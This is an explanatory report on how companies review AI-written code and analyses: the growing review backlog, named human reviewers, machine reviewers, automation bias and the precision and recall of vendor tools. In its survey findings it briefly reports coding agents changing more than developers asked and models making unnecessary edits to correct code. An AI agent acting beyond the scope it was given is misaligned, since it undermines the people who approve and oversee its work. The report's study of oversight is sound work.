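# How organisations check work made by AI, and who checks the checkers

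## What has to be checked, and why checking has become the scarce step

Checking AI-made work means deciding whether to accept the code, analyses and operational changes that AI systems produce, before anyone relies on them. Organisations checked work before AI, too. A second programmer reads a change to the code, a finance manager goes through an analyst's spreadsheet, and a database administrator approves a change to a live system. These habits developed when work took longer to write than to read, but an AI system can now write in minutes what takes a careful person an afternoon to read.

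In this report, the generator is the AI system that produces the work, and a checker is anything that can reject it, whether a person, another model, a test or a rule. A reviewer is a checker, human or machine, that reads the work and judges it. A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input. For example, a program might feed a known order into the refund code and compare the result with the right answer. In software, reviewers usually work on a pull request, which is one proposed change to a codebase that they accept or reject as a whole. Engineers at Meta call it a diff.

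### Three pieces of work

A hypothetical company sells bicycle parts online and uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In one week, the agents deliver three things.

One is a change to the refund code that lets staff refund single items, where previously they could refund only a whole order. An error might let two partial refunds on one order add up to more than the customer paid, or send a refund twice because the connection to the card company dropped and the program tried again. Neither error stops the program, so the bookkeeper finds the discrepancy when reconciling the month's payments, unless a customer reports it first. The company can restore the old code within minutes, but it has to ask each overpaid customer to return the money.

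The agents also write the quarterly revenue analysis, which the managers will use to decide how much stock to order for spring. They join a table of payments to a table of items shipped. An order with three items now appears three times, and so does its payment. The total comes out too high, but not so high that anyone finds it absurd. No later step is sure to reveal this kind of error. The accountants may catch it when they close the year, but if the growth was welcome, perhaps nobody will look. Correcting the figure takes a minute, but by then the stock will already have been delivered.

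The last item is a database migration, which changes the structure of a live database and the data in it. The company has stored payments as decimal amounts and wants to store them in whole cents. The agents' script fills a new column with the old amount times one hundred, then deletes the old column. But yen have no cents, and the payment software reads yen amounts as whole yen, so the script inflates every yen payment a hundredfold. The error may go unnoticed until the first refund to a customer in Japan, and until then the company can fix it by dividing those amounts by one hundred. It is worse if the script skips rows where the currency is blank, because deleting the old column then removes those amounts from the database. The company can recover them only from a backup made before the migration, and only if somebody notices the loss before the company discards the last such backup.

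How soon an error shows is separate from how far the company can undo it. Recovering the refunds is hard even though reverting the refund code is easy. A migration that crashes the shop at noon is alarming, but it may do less damage than one that seems to run normally and loses data.

### Two questions about the same work

A specification is a statement of what the work is supposed to do, separate from the work itself. It may be a formal document, but it is often two sentences in a ticket. A checker can compare the work with the specification. Someone can also check whether the specification describes what the company wanted, and one check can pass while the other fails.

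Suppose a refund ticket reads "refund the list price of the returned item". The code does that, and every test written from the ticket passes. But the customer bought the item at a discount, so the company pays back more than it received. An analysis of revenue can go wrong in the same way. "Revenue" might mean payments received in the quarter or goods delivered in it, and an analysis can be correct under the first meaning but useless to a manager who meant the second. A checker that has only the specification cannot find either mistake, however carefully it works.

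*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* describes knowledge work as deciding, executing and delivering, with AI compressing execution while the other two stages resist automation. If that is right, checking work against its specification will get easier sooner than deciding what the specification should have been. That decision may also get less attention than it used to. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review, told Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, that product managers used to sort through requests before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Gill says this filter has gone and review is the only one left. His company sells review, but the mechanism he describes is plausible regardless.

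Two measures describe how good a checker is. Recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. If the refund change contains ten errors and a reviewer reports eight, of which six are real, recall is 6/10 and precision is 6/8. Low precision wastes people's time on false alarms, while low recall leads to escaped defects, which are errors that pass every check and reach use. Precision is easier to measure because people can check whether each reported error is real. Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors there were, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

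With N changes, d errors in each on average and a recall of r for all the checks together, the expected number of escaped defects is

N × d × (1 − r).

If the volume of work (N) grows and nothing else changes, the number of defects that checkers miss grows in proportion. To keep that number level, the company needs a generator that makes fewer defects per piece of work or checkers that catch a larger share of them.

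### How far writing has outrun reading

The amount of work to be checked has grown quickly. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each diff (code change) merged by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that rise to agentic AI. If both rates applied to the same diffs, each developer would be sending reviewers about three times as many lines as a year earlier, but this is a rough estimate because the first rate covers only diffs merged by humans. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. These are Meta's own figures, and the paper uses them to make the case for the automated review system Meta built for its low-risk diffs.

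*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, studies several hundred companies rather than one. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software engineering departments use to monitor their own activity. Woodruff (2026) summarises the version of 14 November 2026 in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. That version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The data include activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, tickets in the task tracker Jira, calendar entries, and records of when each firm adopted which AI coding tools.

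The design is a difference-in-differences, as TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains in its account of an earlier version. It takes the change at a firm around the date when it adopted agents and subtracts the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted them. The result is the estimated effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. That may not hold, because firms choose when to adopt. If a firm brings in agents just as it starts a large project, the estimate will attribute the project's extra code to the agents. The comparison group also shrinks towards the end. In the earlier version, 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the time the data ended in March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

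The main estimates in the November version, as Woodruff gives them, are these.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline, in the economists' own description) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer takes up the change | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
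| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Firms also moved people towards review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%. Firms cannot easily expand review by hiring, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a newcomer needs time to learn it.

The earlier version found a similar pattern with smaller numbers. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports 30% more lines of code, 23% more pull requests, an increase in average review time from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and no statistically significant gain in completed software. Both versions found that finished work grows much less than code, but it is less certain that finished work grows at all.

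Woodruff had expected reviewers to approve changes with little scrutiny, and he reads the results as evidence against his earlier view. Reviewers read longer and commented more, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. By the formula above, if pull requests rise by 35.7% and each carries as many errors as before, escaped defects stay level only if the share of errors that review misses falls by about a quarter, for example because recall rises from 80% to 85%. That is a considerable achievement for people with a heavier load. It may be partly illusory, because bug tickets are a poor measure of production failures and some errors take longer than the study period to surface. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on incidents and has not been peer reviewed, and that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Jellyfish calls the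 two economists its collaborators.

He also attributes the gap between code and finished work to reviewers catching faults and sending the code back. The earlier version offers some support for this. In it, Infobae reports, the share of pull requests that human reviewers returned for corrections nearly doubled. But the gap would also open if agents split the same work into more pieces, or did small jobs that nobody had filed a ticket for.

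Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar narrowing in other data. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, relays their estimates for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub: autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks further down the chain, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. The textbook production function with that elasticity shows how strongly this binds. Let A be AI effort and H human effort, give them equal weight for the sake of illustration, and output is

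Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and raising A without limit raises it by only 26%. Any further gain has to come from more human effort, or from changing the process so that it needs less. Chen and Stratton reach the same conclusion with their own simulation. If review continues at its present pace, simulated software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off; if review speeds up as fast as coding does, the rise is 341.4%. A five-year simulation is a weak guide to 2031, but it shows a finance director how much the gain could depend on the speed of review.

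The newsletter writer cutlefish, in *TBM 427*, disputes the idea that a single bottleneck has moved from writing to reading. Product development rarely has just one bottleneck, cutlefish argues, and a visible backlog is more often a symptom than the problem. This seems a fair warning about remedies. If pull requests wait because they are too large, or because nobody settled what they were for, a faster reviewer won't fix the cause. The objection does not cast much doubt on the measured delays.

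### Who does the checking now

Infobae reports that about 80% of the firms in an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper used some form of AI code review by March 2026, but that AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests.

Kerner reports a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and gains when buyers believe that review is the bottleneck. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, according to 82% of respondents. However, 58%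 said that when they review the code they understand its intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said that their organisations track escaped defects, so most of these organisations could not tell from their own records whether manual review works. When asked who is accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% named the person who requested it and 14% the person who approved it.

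All of these measurements concern code, where pull requests leave timestamps. When an agent emails a revenue analysis to a manager, there is nothing comparable to count. The imbalance may well be worse for that kind of work, but that is a guess.

### Five views and two disputes

Nobody in this debate proposes to drop checking, but people disagree about which method to rely on most. One camp would rely on a named person who reads the work, understands it and answers for it. A second prefers machine reviewers, arguing that only they can read everything and that a tireless reader with known flaws is better than a human who skims. A third favours deterministic tests and proofs. It wants to depend on judgement as little as possible, and to state what must always hold ("refunds never exceed the payment") in a form that a program can verify. A fourth starts from provenance records, which document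 the inputs, model, instructions and approvals behind a piece of work. A fifth thinks no single method should be the main one everywhere, and that the amount of review should follow the stakes, so that a migration gets far more than a corrected typo.

Much of the disagreement between them is about two questions. The first is whether several checkers miss the same errors. If the model that reviews the refund code tends to overlook what the model that wrote it overlooked, the review adds less than its recall suggests. Bhati asks what independent evidence is left when one model approves another's change. The second question is where the chain of checkers can stop, since every test, reviewer and record can also be wrong.

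## The case for a named human reviewer

The oldest of the five views relies on a named person to review the AI's work. Much of the case for it rests on factors other than the number of errors found, so its supporters do not have to show that a human finds more errors than a machine.

A human reviewer can decide that a change should not be made at all. An agent given a ticket for single-item refunds will write the feature, and tests will show whether it works. A payments engineer might close the ticket instead, knowing that the company is about to leave its card processor, or that staff only asked for the feature because the returns form confuses them.

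Much of what a reviewer uses was never written down. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests by people and by AI. Of the 158 who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, such as business rules, past design decisions and undocumented constraints, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. This evidence comes from reviewers describing their own usefulness. Their advantage will shrink wherever a company writes its reasons down and lets the agents read them, but few companies have written down everything their engineers know.

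A named reviewer can also be held accountable. The company can ask them why they approved something, and they have a job and a reputation to lose. This only works if the reviewer can stop the work, because otherwise the company has someone to blame but no check on the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate, whose rejection blocks the change.

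The last argument is that reviewing code can help an organisation understand its own systems. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers working without AI had to understand unfamiliar code before they could change it, so anyone who contributed had shown some understanding. A person can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests without showing any such understanding. If no employee writes the refund code or reads it closely, the company may find during an outage that nobody there knows how it works. Reading code probably teaches employees less than writing it did, but it may be the only chance they still have to learn how it works.

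### Where the rule of a second person comes from

Several older practices use the same idea. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal procedure for inspecting code. A trained moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester each prepare alone and then meet. One paraphrases the code while the others look for errors, which they log but do not try to solve. The programmer then corrects the errors and the moderator confirms the fixes. The pace is deliberately slow, on the order of a hundred lines an hour.

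Accountants have an even older rule, called separation of duties, under which no single person may request, approve and record a payment. Fraud then requires two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. Many software departments copy the rule by forbidding programmers to approve their own changes.

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get things changed. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced it with a revised text that excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore doesn't require effective challenge for work made by AI agents, but it is still a useful standard for reviewing that work.

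Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not apply to a refund function or a revenue analysis. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), has postponed this and other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027.

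Each of these arrangements requires more than a signature. The checker has to be someone other than the author, know enough to object, and have the power to stop the work. These conditions are a fair test of what human review has become in companies that use agents heavily.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

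Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That increase includes the effects of everything that changed at the company over the period. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use, at its April 2026 level, contributed a factor of 1.46.

Review changed more than output did. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold.

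| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* gives the same figures for human and automated review, but doesn't separate commented approvals from silent ones. The 

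distinction matters here because a silent approval shows little more than that somebody clicked a button. The shares also don't show how much the totals grew. If the table and the 3.1-fold growth cover the same period, the number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two thirds, even though their share of the total fell sharply, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

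Careful review did not return to its earlier speed, either. For the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review, the time from first commit to merge or close was at least 63 hours before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by having work bypass careful human review.

Developers at this company change far too much code for their colleagues to inspect it by Fagan's procedure. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. At a hundred lines an hour, each member of an inspection team would have needed about 52 hours to inspect one colleague's monthly output before the mandate, and would now need 125, which is most of a working month. The figures count deleted lines and some generated ones, so this overstates the burden, but inspecting all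 that code this way would still be impractical.

### What a flat revert rate can show

The company's usual quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

Commented reviews fell by almost half as a share of pull requests, and nothing measurable got worse. This is evidence against the fear that the company would merge many changes so bad that engineers had to revert them immediately. A sceptic could also infer that the comments had not been worth much, but the data don't settle that. Automated review arrived as human review declined, so it may have caught what people no longer did. The models also improved over the same months, and a merge rate is weak evidence once the people and tools deciding on merges have changed.

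Reverts are also a narrow kind of evidence. Engineers revert a change when its fault shows quickly and undoing the whole change is the easiest fix. If the refund code overpaid some customers, an engineer would probably correct it weeks later and leave the feature in place, and the correction would count as a bug fix. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They checked whether engineers who submitted AI-written changes went on to open fixes in the same repository unusually often, and found no sign of it, but the test was coarse because they had no data on which files each fix touched. They also had no data on incidents and do not claim to have ruled out a decline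 in quality.

Even at a constant error rate, the number of errors grows with the volume of work. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and hidden errors would have tripled along with the volume if their share had stayed the same.

### Who reviews agents' work elsewhere

One firm with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is an extreme case. Public code on GitHub gives a wider view, although researchers disagree about what it shows.

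Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Among pull requests that got any review, agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of those written by other agents and 52.93% of those written by people. People visibly took part in about 30% of pull requests of either kind. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Duma and colleagues add that a maintainer can read a change and leave no trace, so the records understate human attention by an unknown amount.

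Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories over time. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the steady level for human-written ones. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Whether this counts as independent review depends on who is considered the author. Under separation of duties, the person who requested the change and steered the agent is the author, or close to it, so the change has had no independent review. Agarwal and colleagues found that their conclusion about independent review reversed depending on whom they treated as the author.

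*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts only formal reviews by a human other than the author. AI-written pull requests were reviewed less often than the rest, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with who uses agents than with how reviewers treat agents' code. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, evidently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from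 core members. A company that relied on human review would want those developers' work checked more closely than core members' work.

There is also some evidence against neglect. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. Some of those comments may have been instructions to agents, of the kind Duma and colleagues counted.

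### Why careful people approve bad work

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% initially trusted these changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If time ran out while part of a change was still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They also said they relied less on tests and more on reasoning through the critical cases themselves.

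This strictness is harder to find when somebody measures it. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The experimenters varied the label (human or AI) and the complexity of the code. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. One experiment on single revisions can't show how people review over a week of real work, but it suggests that a reviewer's declared suspicion of AI gives little protection against errors in complicated changes.

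Psychologists call one cause automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users missed the event far more often than volunteers without one. Many also followed the aid when the gauges showed it was wrong. Spinellis applies the same two kinds of error to code. A reviewer accepts a duplicated routine because the machine proposed it, or doesn't notice that the machine never wrote a test. He offers no data of his own on reviewers, but the parallel is close, because passing tests and a clean report from an AI reviewer are also aids that are usually right.

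A related problem is approval fatigue, in which a reviewer's attention declines after approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. If 2% of changes contain a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time, and if errors take months to surface, daily experience gives that reviewer no reason to read more closely. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. That could be fatigue or a sensible response to agents that had earned some trust, and approval counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

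Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about reviewing code written by agents and about approving actions, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, while the agent works. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, but 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, nearly the same as the 67% among the other developers. Approving actions is the more worrying task for the company's database migration, because any damage would happen when the script runs.

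Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without careful review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. The sample was self-selected and the answers were self-reported, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, though people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness.

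### The defenders' reply

Supporters of human review can accept most of this and still hold their position. They argue that the evidence shows what happens when a company triples the number of changes without changing the reviewer's job, so they would change what reaches the reviewer and when.

One remedy is to make changes smaller. The experiment by Singh and colleagues supports this, since complexity led developers to accept wrong code. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Splitting one large approval into ten small ones may also cause the fatigue it was meant to prevent, so a person must be able to judge each piece separately.

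Another approach is to make the author supply evidence. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which appears to draw on the same 239 respondents as their other paper, Rahman and colleagues report that reviewers were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, validation beyond the automatic test run, and an identifiable person who would own it after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. Some projects already make such demands. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. The evidence is worth little unless it is somewhat independent of the AI that wrote the change. Several respondents complained of AI-written tests and explanations that were shallow or overconfident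 and needed checking themselves.

The most promising way to decide whether a change should exist is to review the intent before an agent writes anything. A half-page plan takes minutes to read, and rejecting it wastes no code. Developers gave Wu and colleagues several reasons for interrupting an agent: 65% had stepped in because it misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. A reviewer could catch many of those misunderstandings in a plan. Reviewing the plan can't show whether the code follows it, though, so somebody or something still has to check the result.

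None of these studies measured whether the remedies reduce escaped defects. The case for them rests on plausible mechanisms and on what reviewers say they need.

### The refund change under a named reviewer

Suppose the bicycle-parts company names Marta, who has looked after its payment code for four years, as the reviewer of the refund change. A colleague wrote the ticket and will direct the agent, so that Marta is not approving her own work. The company sets up its repository so that the change cannot go live without her approval.

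She starts with the ticket, which specifies the list price of the returned item. She knows that most customers buy during a sale, so she changes it to the price paid. She also asks what should happen to an order that qualified for free delivery only because of the item being returned. Nobody had thought about this. It is a business decision, and the sales manager makes it in two minutes.

Next she asks for the work to be split into two pull requests, one for the calculation of the refund amount and the cap on total refunds, and the other for the screens that staff will use. She wants the first to include the results of two tests, one in which staff refund every item on a discounted order separately, and one in which the connection drops after the card company has received the request. Then she reads the few dozen lines that determine how much money leaves the account, and skims the code for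 the screens.

If the second trial is badly built, the duplicate refund is the error Marta is most likely to miss. Each line of the code may look correct, because the fault lies in how the card company handles a repeated request. Marta asked for that trial because she remembers an outage two years ago. If she is on holiday, approval passes to a colleague who joined in the spring, after the outage.

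## The case for machine reviewers that read everything

Few companies have enough people like Marta to review every change their agents write. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, almost a third of pull requests got no human review. A machine reviewer can read all of them within minutes of submission. Supporters consider this the decisive advantage, because a reviewer can't find problems in work it hasn't read.

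Their second argument is that refuting a change often takes less work than producing it. An agent writing code for single-item refunds has to work out how the shop stores orders, discounts and payments, and get all of it right. A reviewer can refute the result by finding one order on which the refunds add up to more than the customer paid. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. They write that producing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted guesses and checks. However, a reviewer that finds no counterexample hasn't proved that the code is right.

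### How an agentic reviewer works

The first machine reviewers read very little of the code around a change. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise short pieces of code. It caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors who typically spent fifty minutes on each piece, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. CriticGPT could not open other files, so it could not find faults in how the code it was given worked with the rest of the program.

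Current reviewers are agents that start by collecting context. To review the refund change, an agent opens the changed lines, the code that calls the card company, the settings for retrying failed requests and the existing tests. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

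Next, the reviewer guesses at a fault, such as the duplicate refund after a dropped connection. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service the company sells, in which several agents make such guesses in parallel, each looking for a different class of error.

The reviewer can then test the guess by running code. It writes a small program that imitates the card company, accepts the first request, cuts the connection and counts the refunds. Two refunds confirm the fault. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of review agents, found that they mostly read and search, and that only about 8% of their steps ran code.

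A verification step then tries to eliminate false alarms. The reviewer drops the finding if the refund code already sends a reference number and the card company ignores repeated requests with the same number. It then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines.

Anthropic says the average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the average developer submitted about 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing each one once would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer a month. That is a lot for a software tool, but far less than paying people to read the same code closely.

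### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will find more errors, but people soon stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues therefore weigh the expected benefit of a comment against its costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A comment is worth making if the result is positive. The following invented figures for the bicycle-parts company show how the rule works.

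| Comment | P(correct) | Cost saved | Human verification | False alarm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retry can send the refund twice | 0.7 | $1,500 | $50 | $40 | $988 |
| The migration skips payments with a blank currency | 0.1 | $20,000 | $50 | $40 | $1,914 |
| This variable name is unclear | 0.9 | $5 | $5 | $40 | −$4.50 |

If S is the cost saved, V the cost of verification and F the cost of a false alarm, the rule favours a comment when

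P(correct) > (V + F) / (S + F).

The refund comment passes if it has a 6% chance of being right. The migration comment passes at less than half a percent, because lost data is so expensive. A reviewer following the rule literally would therefore raise some very unlikely faults.

Each false alarm takes time to check and makes later correct comments less useful, because a database administrator who has looked into nine wrong warnings will probably skim the tenth. Checking a comment can also take longer than expected. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls comments that looked wrong at first and took an hour of digging to confirm as right.

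Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say they favoured precision, accepting modestly lower recall to get comments that developers would trust, because people bypass a noisy tool. Users can adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical faults to reporting as many as possible. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it favours recall in its automated checks, since a false alarm there does not interrupt anyone's work.

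Products balance recall and precision very differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which also tests its own tool, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a recall of 23–29% with two of the models it ran on, but a precision of only 7–8%. A developer would read about thirteen comments for each one that matched a known issue. Codex had a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%.

### What OpenAI reported

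By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company and every pull request inside it. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

A code change is only a rough sign that the review comment was right, because a busy author may ignore a correct comment and an agent may act on a wrong one. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, by giving them review comments from GitHub Copilot. On five pull requests without defects, each model edited the code unnecessarily in 12 of 15 runs. On pull requests with defects, Copilot's review did not significantly change how often the models fixed the defect. Authors at OpenAI often use Codex to respond to the AI reviewer's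 comments, so some of the changes behind the 46% may also have been unnecessary.

The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at judging code from its own model. It could also mean that people put less effort into code they didn't write. The percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computing power refutation takes. They took issues that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's codebase and that people had confirmed, and measured how many the current reviewer found again with different amounts of computing power. It still found a large share of the severe issues with a small fraction of what the generator had used, which supports the argument that checking can take less computing power than writing. However, as they reduced the reviewer's computing power, recall fell faster on model-written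 code than on human-written code, so if a company cut back on review, recall would suffer most on code written by its agents. The test also covers only known issues, so a reviewer could do well on it while missing every fault of a kind that nobody had yet noticed.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic launched its code review service in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, 16% of the company's own pull requests used to get substantive review comments, and 54% now do. The reviewer reports something on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

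That last figure measures precision, not recall. Suppose a hundred changes contain a hundred errors and the reviewer reports twenty, all of them real. Engineers will mark none of its findings as incorrect, but eighty errors will still get through. The figure also tends to overstate precision, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not mark it as incorrect. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that far more changes get comments, not that fewer errors get through.

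Both companies have since published figures closer to recall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that, in a retrospective analysis, automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a similar exercise at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Datadog reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents, ran Codex on them and asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether its comments would have made a difference. The engineers said yes for more than ten incidents, about 22% of those examined. They already knew what had gone wrong, so a vague comment may have looked more useful to them than it would have at the time.

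These figures estimate what a machine reviewer adds to a company's existing checks, because the errors had already passed those checks. In the formula from the first section, N × d × (1 − r), catching a third of the errors that now escape would offset a 50% rise in the volume of work, and catching 22% would offset a 28% rise. Chen and Stratton estimated that pull requests rose by 35.7% when firms adopted coding agents, so a machine reviewer would roughly offset the increase at an ordinary firm. It would fall far short at Anthropic itself, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The comparison is crude because incidents are only the most visible escaped defects.

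### Independent tests

All of these figures come from companies that sell the reviewers or, in Datadog's case, from a customer story on the seller's website. Independent researchers have also tested machine reviewers, and their results are mixed.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that open-source projects had already fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked machine reviewers to review that pull request. The best systems found about a third of the 174 known defects, and the two strongest models found between 46% and 49% of the severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known defects, but 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would have rated it highly.

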